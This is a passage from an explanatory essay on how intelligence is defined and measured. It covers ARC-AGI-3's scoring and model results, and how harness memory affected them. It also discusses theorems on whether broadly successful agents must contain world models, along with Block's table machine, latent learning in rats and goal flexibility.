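Much of the disagreement disappears once both sides start counting experience at the same stage. If counting starts at birth for a person and at random parameters for a model, childhood and pretraining are both experience, and people learn language from far less text. If it starts when each is first given a new task, childhood and pretraining are both part of the priors, and either the person or the model could learn faster. Comparing a model's entire training with the half-hour an adult spends on a new game uses the first starting point for the model and the second for the adult.

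### Training on each task or generalising to it

Sample efficiency matters most where data is scarce. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo contrasts two ways of building systems that can do many things. In the task-based approach, developers train a system for each task. Ngo compares this with electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a purpose-built device for each use. In the generalisation-based approach, a system takes on new tasks with little or no specific training by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. Ngo gives GPT-2 and GPT-3 as early examples of this approach, because they learned to predict text and could then do other language tasks.

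Ngo thought the task-based approach could achieve a lot wherever developers can collect or simulate plenty of data. But running a company draws on many skills over long periods, and nobody can practise it millions of times. He expected an AI able to do such a job to develop general skills on tasks with abundant data and then need only a little experience of the job itself. People learned to manage companies in a similar way, using general skills their distant ancestors developed for very different tasks.

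If both kinds of system succeed equally widely, they get the same score on a measure of breadth alone, such as Legg and Hutter's. To tell them apart, an examiner needs to test them on tasks the developers could not have trained for and measure how much experience each system uses on those tasks.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games built for this purpose, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and acts by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

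As in the earlier puzzles, the designers avoided language and learned symbols. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed some luck on the tutorial levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level.

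The public can play 25 of the games. The other 110 are private, harder and deliberately different, which makes it more difficult for developers to train for them. In ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, including those spent finding out how it works. If a system completes a level in a actions and the human baseline is h, its score for the level is

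S = min(1.15, h/a)².

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. The foundation stops a system that has used five times the baseline on a level.

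The searcher would do very badly under these rules. If people typically opened a box in ten tries, the examiner would stop the searcher after 50 tries, and by then it would have opened about one box in 20.

The score counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for any length of time between moves, or run a program that tests a million plans, without losing points. In Wentworth's terms, the score penalises searching the territory but not searching the map. The foundation describes action efficiency as a single stand-in for data, time, computation and risk. It is a good stand-in for data and risk, since fewer actions mean less experience and fewer chances to do damage. It is less good for computation, because a system can take fewer actions by computing more.

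### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the private games, 0.50%. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for two newer models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 soon scored higher, and that models had by then solved six of the 25 public games.

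The largest jump came in September with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

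| When reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures for the standard harness come from Faisal, and most of those for the adapter also appear in ARC Prize's list of results. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by more than ten points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is slightly ahead with the adapter.

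Systems other than the companies' own models have also made progress. The 2026 competition ran offline on modest hardware, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card in nine hours. But some models that do well on ARC-AGI-2 still fail on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%. Some of the gap may be due to the harness, but these results are still a reason not to treat success at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle as a general ability to learn.

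### Why keeping earlier reasoning changes the score

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored so badly on simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two causes, both in the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, and in a long game the model lost the observations from which it had learned the rules.

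When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

Astra's results show the same effect on a larger scale. Its score rises from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort with the standard harness, but stays between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than it does at maximum effort without the adapter. ARC Prize found that, on the runs that succeeded under both harnesses, the adapter cut token use by 49% and made play about 3.66 times faster.

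Memory has such a large effect because the test rewards learning over many moves. An agent that forgets why it ruled out an idea may test it again, and the extra actions lower its score. The score squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the system's, so a system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%. The gap between the harnesses' scores may therefore exaggerate the difference in behaviour. Extra actions can also push a system past the limit at which the foundation stops it, and it then loses the later levels, which carry most of the weight.

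The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply to OpenAI that official scores use one standard setup, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. That setup is fair for comparing models with one another. The adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because the human testers kept their memories between moves. The adapter also contains no information about the games. The foundation now reports both scores, though it still believes that a future general AI should manage with the standard setup.

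A harness can also contain a strategy for playing, which makes it a prior in Chollet's sense. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each game's rules as a program and plan with it. The models reached 99% on the public games in July, two months before Astra. But the public games are the easier ones. Also, whenever a first run scored below 80, a stronger model played the game again and the better score counted, so the 99% only loosely measures performance on "first contact".

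Other designs store what they learn outside the model. The agents in Frieder's system test their ideas with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. Their parameters do not change in response to the test games, so everything they learn about a game is in those files and in the text they are processing. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's best-paper prize by giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

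### What human parity leaves out

The foundation had set the pass mark at matching or exceeding human action efficiency on private games that a system sees for the first time. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, and a run at slightly lower effort scored the 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", and ARC Prize agrees that Astra matched and surpassed people by this measure. The baseline leaves out people who failed to finish the level, which if anything makes the comparison harder for Astra.

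The foundation found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, its action efficiency is generally within the human range. Astra achieved this by writing compact symbolic models of the games in its notes. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could complete the games.

Machines now do very well on the test designed for Chollet's definition, but this doesn't show that they meet it. By the foundation's definition, an artificial general intelligence could learn every skill that people can learn, and would learn it just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of skills, and its games have fixed rules, no element of chance and a definite end. When the foundation released the games, before these results, it said that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

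A more serious problem is that the tests don't account for what the models had already learned. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a researcher's account of training a very small model, objects that ARC's leaderboards include the cost of running a system but not of pretraining it. It argues that with unlimited training, developers can make almost any test resemble something the model has already seen. In Chollet's formula, the number of actions is a rough measure of experience, and nobody has measured the priors. Astra could therefore be a less efficient learner than a person even if it needed half as many actions.

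This objection limits what we can conclude from the score, but it doesn't fully account for it. The private games had no close public counterparts to train on, and even vast earlier knowledge helps in a new game only if the model can tell which parts apply. Inkling 2 Small and V4.1 Flash were also trained at large scale, and neither scored above 6%.

The cost of computing is easier to see, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost of the run, though cost doesn't affect the score. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Most of that paid for their time, and electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. People are still well ahead on these games by any definition that divides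 performance by the resources used.

The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will concern invention. Faisal says its tasks will require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. Critics may see this as another change of standard, though the foundation has always said that its tests are meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that the gap will move. But invention is also somewhat different from what Chollet's formula measures, which is how efficiently a system learns tasks that someone else has set. A system could excel at that without ever coming up with a problem or an idea of its own.

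### Models trained on ARC alone

One way to remove the uncertainty about pretraining is to use a model that has had none. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, that starts from random parameters. Training it and running it on all the puzzles took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card and cost 67 cents in total. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

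The network trains on ARC and similar puzzle collections, along with recoloured, rotated and mirrored copies. It also trains on the example grids of all the evaluation puzzles together, but not on their answers. The essay acknowledges that this makes the comparison with people less direct, since a person usually sees one puzzle at a time. When the network trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* reports the same 20% for CompressARC under the same restriction. So more than half of the 44% depended on what the network had learned from other puzzles.

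Built-in assumptions mattered about as much. The network normally receives each cell's position in a form that preserves the layout of the grid. When the researcher replaced this with a single running number for each cell, the score dropped by 20 points to 24%. The layout contains no answers to any puzzle, but it makes rules about neighbouring cells and straight lines much easier to find. As in the locksmith example, a better assumption improved the result with the same amount of data.

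Large language models such as GPT-6.2 score far higher. The essay attributes these scores mainly to training on large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles, but offers only indirect evidence, chiefly that language models which had mastered ARC-AGI-1 started again near the bottom on ARC-AGI-2. It proposes banning artificial data on the two older tests so that they measure sample efficiency.

Chollet's formula could rank the 67-cent network above GPT-6.2 on the puzzles that both can solve, if GPT-6.2 already contained most of the solutions. GPT-6.2 would still get credit for the many puzzles that only it can solve, unless it already contained those solutions too. To decide which is more intelligent, someone would have to estimate how much of each solution GPT-6.2 already contained.

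## Whether wide success requires a model of the world

Someone would have to look inside GPT-6.2 to find out how much of a solution it already contained. Measuring optimisation power or universal intelligence doesn't require this, because both depend only on results. Chollet's formula counts what a system knows, but that knowledge can take any form. None of the three definitions includes a world model, so the model learner gets no extra credit for being able to predict what all 1,024 codes would do.

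Leaving world models out of a definition of intelligence may be a mistake, since someone who understands a lock seems to have something that a person with a list of codes lacks. But the omission would do no harm if wide success required a world model, because any system that succeeded widely would then have one.

### Block's table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block asks whether behaviour alone can make a system intelligent. He starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, Block replaces their verdict with a stricter definition, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

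He then describes a machine that meets this definition. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. A large team of programmers records every possible conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next sentence from it. After each new message, it looks for recordings that match everything typed so far. The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance and the intelligence is theirs.

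Block accepts that Martians could process information very differently from people and still be intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, repeating what someone else worked out, doesn't count as intelligence. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's games will be brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess.

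One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a claim about what "intelligence" means has to hold in every logically possible case. This reply works against an analysis of the everyday concept. It works less well against a definition of Carnap's kind, which can be useful even if it misclassifies a machine that will never exist. Block says this defence would have some force if anyone had shown that such a definition was fruitful. Legg and Hutter's definition has led to several theorems, so the defence is stronger for it than for the definition Block was attacking.

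Another possible reply uses Newell and Simon's idea that intelligence keeps search from exploding. The definition could require a system both to reply sensibly and to avoid this explosion. Block answers that this gives up on defining intelligence by behaviour, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also doubts the condition would work. People might fail if they had to avoid the explosion altogether, but if a system only had to postpone it for long enough, a compressed version of his machine might pass a short test.

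Block also describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. The computation it needs doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, yet he thinks it isn't intelligent either. This example is less persuasive than the table, since the simulation goes through every step of the person's thinking.

A table that lists the codes of all the boxes is a small version of Block's machine. The theorems below concern what a successful system must contain.

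### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* says that the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but that people disagree about whether it proves what its title claims.

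Conant and Ashby consider a system in state S, a regulator that makes a response R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the entropy

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. Varying its response has no benefit either, so an optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness makes exactly one response to each state.

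Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that this is not what people mean by a model. A device that receives the opening code for each box and enters it makes one response to each state, so it counts as a model even though it only copies its input. The original proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly. Wentworth removes this assumption, but even then the theorem shows only that a good regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the state. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

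Wentworth's repair adds a delay. The regulator first receives some data X and decides what to keep in its memory M. Later it receives further information, which determines which of several "games" it has to play, and only then does it respond. The repaired theorem has four conditions:

- the regulator makes optimal decisions;
- information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it;
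- storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without playing worse;
- the games are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different probabilities for the state, at least one game requires different play.

Under these conditions, M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probabilities of the system's possible states given the data. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities, the same strategy is best for both, so telling them apart would waste memory. If they imply different probabilities, some game requires a different strategy for each, so the regulator has to tell them apart.

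The boxes show why the variety of games matters. Suppose an agent sees the marks on a box, someone covers them, and the agent then hears whether to open the box or set off the alarm. If the request were always to open the box, the agent would need to remember only the opening code, which takes 10 bits. Because the request could be either, the agent must remember both codes. There are 1,024 × 1,023 possible pairs, so this takes just under 20 bits. With unlimited storage, however, the agent could remember the marks and work out a code once it knew the goal.

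The repair explains why an agent with several possible goals would build a model in advance. But its conditions are demanding, since real agents are rarely optimal and store more than the minimum information. Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) don't require a model inside the agent. They show that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as if it had one. But this interpretation is available even for very simple regulators, so we learn little about intelligence from it.

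### How much one observation can add

Wentworth's regulator has to remember what it observed. The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), asked how much an observation can help a controller in the first place. They compare "open-loop" controllers, which act without looking at the system, with "closed-loop" controllers, which observe it first. Their result is

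ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

ΔH_closed and ΔH_open are the amounts by which closed-loop and open-loop controllers can reduce the system's entropy. I(X; C) is how many bits of information the closed-loop controller has about the system's initial state.

One of their examples is a single binary digit that the controller can flip or leave alone. We can extend it to ten switches, each equally likely to be up or down, so that the entropy is 10 bits. A controller that flips switches without looking leaves the entropy at 10 bits. A controller that sees three of the switches can set those three to up, which removes 3 bits. A lever that pushed every switch up would make observation unnecessary, because it would give the same result from any starting position.

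A controller must observe some systems constantly. In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow over time. If the controller's uncertainty doubles at every step and its actions can't slow this growth, it needs at least one new bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from increasing.

Wentworth later asked on the forum LessWrong how many bits of optimisation an agent can gain from observing one bit. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* answers "arbitrarily many", which seems to contradict Touchette and Lloyd. A simple device shows how this can happen. It has 100 switches in random positions, a key that is equally likely to be up or down, and two buttons marked "up" and "down". Pressing the button that matches the key moves all 100 switches down, and pressing the other does nothing. The device starts with 101 bits of entropy, 100 from the switches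 and 1 from the key.

| What the controller does | Entropy afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a button without looking | 51 bits | 50 bits |
| Looks at the key, then presses the matching button | 1 bit | 100 bits |

The single observed bit adds 50 bits to the reduction, and it would add 500 if there were 1,000 switches. This is within the limit because Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines ΔH_open as the largest open-loop reduction possible from any starting distribution. If the key is certain to be up and the switches are random, a controller that always presses "up" removes all 100 bits without looking. The limit is therefore 100 + 1 = 101 bits, and the closed-loop controller removes 100. The summary of their first paper is easy to misread as defining ΔH_open as what a controller could achieve on the same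 device without looking. The limit would then be 50 + 1 = 51 bits, and the closed-loop controller would break it.

The limit also covers only one round of observation and action. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for several rounds very weak, because it guarantees only that some strategy stays within the corresponding limit.

*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* adds that a bit can have such large effects only if the world is already set up for it. Here, whoever built the device did most of the optimization. The controller also has to press the matching button, and I(X; C) doesn't measure the controller's knowledge of what the buttons do. Touchette and Lloyd's result therefore limits what an agent can do without information about a system's current state, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a model of how the system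 works.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it without any internal representation. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that this can't be entirely right for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, by showing how to recover the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices alone.

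Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes. They define a world model as an approximation of all these probabilities.

The agent receives a goal and follows a deterministic policy. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For some failure rate δ below 1, the agent must achieve every goal up to a maximum depth n with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

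Richens and colleagues recover each probability by offering the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a worn switch goes up 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and the agent can reset it after every push. The agent gets the following either-or goal, for some number k:

- push the switch first, and then have it go up at most k times in 100 further pushes; or
- pull a lever first, and then have it go up more than k times in 100 pushes.

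The agent can't influence how often the switch goes up, so its first action shows which result it treats as more likely. If k is 50, a perfect agent pulls the lever. As k rises, it keeps pulling the lever until k reaches 70, then pushes the switch. Dividing 70 by 100 gives an estimate of 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and result yields the whole model. An imperfect agent may change its choice too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how early or late that change can be.

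The error of the estimate for a probability p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A hundred pushes correspond to a depth of 201, because each push takes two steps and the first action adds one. For the worn switch, the formula gives these limits:

| Depth of the goals | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0.145 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.046 |
| 201 | 0.5 | 0.065 |
| 201 | 0.9 | 0.145 |
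| 20,001 | 0.9 | 0.014 |

Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must therefore have learned accurate probabilities if it can handle very long goals. But its probabilities for rare events may still be inaccurate. For an event with probability 0.001, a goal depth of 201 and no failures, the formula allows an error of about 0.003, three times the probability.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about any particular probability from such an agent's policy. In a world where all actions work equally well, every short-sighted policy is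 optimal, whatever the probabilities are.

Opening a box at the first attempt is a short-sighted goal, so the policy learner's success doesn't imply that it has a world model. The theorem would apply to an agent that could carry out any long sequence of openings and alarms on boxes that lock again. The mechanism is deterministic, so every p is 0 or 1 and the largest possible error is zero. Anyone could then work out from the agent's choices exactly which code opens each box and which sets off the alarm.

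### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to any policy that is good enough, however the agent produces it. The policy could even be an enormous table, like Block's, that gives the right action for every goal and every history. Such a table would contain a world model in their sense, since the same bets would recover the probabilities from it. They point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. So the theorem shows that an agent with this kind of wide success must have information about how its world works, but it doesn't refute Block's view that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

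The theorem also doesn't cover agents that start out ignorant and learn as they go. In the bet on the worn switch, the agent's first action decides which result it needs, and the agent has to choose that action before it has tried anything. An agent that knew nothing about the switch would often choose badly. The searcher never faces this choice, because it can try another code after every failure. When mistakes do little harm and there is no deadline, an agent can achieve a goal such as opening the box without a world model.

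Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They are right that a general agent needs the information in a world model. But developers can still train a network directly on many goals and let that information form during training, without building in a model. The theorem doesn't settle the practical question of whether building an explicit model is better.

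An experiment tested a simplified version of the method for recovering a model from an agent's behaviour, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With up to 50 repetitions per goal, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Each agent already used an explicit model to plan, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from behaviour, but it is no evidence that agents trained without a model develop one.

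*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything, and its proof uses much simpler goals. Both changes make the result more relevant to real agents. The new proof needs goals that combine only two alternatives, whereas each goal in the original proof includes every possible order of successes and failures, about 10³⁰ sequences for 100 pushes.

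In a related theorem from 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer on a box always come on together because the lamp's circuit triggers the buzzer. An agent can plan well if it knows only that both will come on. But if someone disconnects the lamp, the agent has to know which one triggers the other to predict whether the buzzer will still sound.

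"World model" can also mean something much less complete than a table of all the probabilities. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies the term to video generators and learned simulators as well, and says that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Such a model may be enough for most of what people want an agent to do, but the theorem guarantees a more complete one only for agents that can handle the full range of goals it requires.

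### Latent learning in rats

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether rats learn about a maze without a reward. They put three groups of hungry rats through the same maze once a day and counted how often the rats entered dead ends. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards.

The rats that always got food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never got any improved only a little. Until day 11, the third group did about as badly as the rats that never got food. By day 12, after a single reward, its errors had dropped to about the level of the group that had always got food. These rats must have learned a good deal about the maze during the first ten days, although their behaviour had hardly shown it. Tolman called this latent learning, and later argued that rats form a "cognitive map"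 of their surroundings.

A measure based on results would have given the two unfed groups the same low score on day 10. That is correct if it is meant to measure only what they achieved, but it would have missed what the third group could do as soon as there was a reward. The experiment is strong evidence that animals can learn without a reward, but weaker evidence that they form a map. The rats could have learned which turns led to dead ends, one junction at a time, without representing the maze as a whole.

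### The rules that GPT-6 Astra wrote

The games in ARC-AGI-3 also require players to learn before they know the goal. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote compact models of each game in its notes as logical rules, and that it developed its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning moves. A player with the right rules can test a plan in its notes before making any moves.

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain this behaviour, because Astra began each game without knowing its rules. The rules Astra wrote also don't prove that a world model is necessary, because ARC Prize didn't compare Astra with a version that couldn't write them. The harness by Zeng and colleagues comes closer to such a test, since it required Claude models to plan with written rules. But it also changed other things, so the models' high scores can't be credited to the rules alone. Both cases show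 that explicit world models can work very well in small worlds with fixed rules.

### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work. Prediction means anticipating what one will observe, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A driver going to the airport predicts that a traffic light is about to change, and steers by choosing turns that lead there. Chen's two-part definition has a similar structure.

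Yudkowsky's measure in bits scores only steering. A definition that lists prediction separately credits abilities that results may not reveal, such as what Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats knew about the maze. It would also distinguish the policy learner from the model learner on a new box, where both steer equally well but only the model learner can predict what the other codes would do.

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows that an agent that can steer towards enough long-term goals must have the information it needs to predict. However, an agent can predict well without steering towards anything. If the model learner had no preference between an open box and a closed one, it could still predict what every code would do, but it would have no reason to enter any of them.

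Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that good predictors tend to agree because they are all trying to match the same world, whereas equally good steerers may steer toward different outcomes. Two agents with perfect models of the lock would agree about all 1,024 codes, even if one wanted to open the box and the other to set off the alarm.

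## Pursuing new goals

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James proposed the choice of means to a future end as the mark of mind. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he soon climbs it or finds another route. James summed up the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means".

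Physiologists had already applied this kind of test to frogs. If acid irritates the right knee of a headless frog, its right foot wipes the acid off. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that even the spinal cord acts for a purpose. Flint's more recent definition of an optimising system uses a similar test, since such a system keeps returning to its target after a disturbance.

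James's test keeps the goal fixed and changes the obstacles. Another test is to change the goal while leaving the system's knowledge as it is. A system passes this test if it has goal flexibility, the ability to pursue a newly given goal without anyone rebuilding or retraining it. The headless frog passes James's test, but nothing suggests that it could use its legs for a purpose someone else had chosen.

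### Sounding the alarm

Suppose the four systems in the box example now have to set off the alarm instead of opening the box. The searcher tries the codes in the same order as before and needs only a new test for when to stop. The table and the policy learner still enter the code that opens the box, which doesn't set off the alarm. The model learner works out from the marks which code sets off the alarm.

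| System | Average tries to open a new box | Average tries to sound its alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 512.5 | 512.5 |
| Table | Fails | Fails |
| Policy learner | 1 | Fails until someone retrains it |
| Model learner | 1 | 1 |

The policy learner's skill is almost useless for the new goal, because it only rules out the opening code as the alarm code. If the policy learner were given the searcher's routine, it would have 1,023 codes left to try and would need 512 tries on average, half a try fewer than the searcher. So a search procedure can be completely flexible about goals without learning anything, and a learned skill that is excellent for one goal can be useless for another.

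A developer could train the policy learner on both goals, with the request as an extra input. The learner would then handle both goals on new boxes, but a third kind of request would require more training. The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that if the requests became varied and long enough, a policy able to meet them all would contain a world model.

### Where each definition puts the goal

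Yudkowsky's measure in bits requires a single preference ordering. If the ordering ranks the alarm highest and everything else equally, the model learner scores 10 bits and the policy learner 0. Their average scores over the old goal and the new one are 10 and 5 bits, respectively. Muehlhauser's standard distribution of preferences would extend this average to many goals.

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment supplies the reward, so a new goal is either a new environment or a change within one. For example, an environment might reward opening the first 100 boxes and then reward sounding the alarm. An agent that knows the mechanism and notices that opening boxes no longer earns reward can sound the alarm on the next box to test whether that does. An agent that knows only the opening codes has to search for alarm codes and loses reward in the meantime. The formula reflects this difference,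 but it combines the ability to pursue a new goal with the ability to find out what the goal is. ARC-AGI-3 also combines them, because its players have to infer an unstated goal.

Chollet's formula treats a new goal as another task within its scope. If we count the trained model learner as the system under test, it already contains nearly the whole solution to the alarm task. It therefore earns almost nothing, like the table on the boxes it lists, even though it sounds the alarm on its first attempt. So a system's score on Chollet's formula isn't evidence for or against its goal flexibility.

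### Accepting any goal

*Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (Liron, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes goal flexibility as the defining feature of general intelligence. It calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can take an arbitrary goal as input and effectively steer the future towards it. The name alludes to Turing-completeness, the property of a computer that can run any program. Arcade games once had circuits built for a single game, but now even an electric toothbrush contains a general-purpose processor that runs toothbrush software. A goal-complete AI would take a goal as input in the way that such a processor takes a program. Liron considers humans goal-complete, unlike other animals, because people can represent any goal in a large domain and can often think of something that would help to achieve it.

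A commenter under *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* objected that the "no free lunch" theorems make goal-completeness meaningless. The commenter argued that most possible goals are as arbitrary as an exact position for every atom in the universe, and that, averaged over all possible goals, a person does no better than a generator of random actions. Liron replied that the same pedantic objection would apply to Turing-completeness, since most possible programs print endless near-random digits and no real computer could run them to completion.

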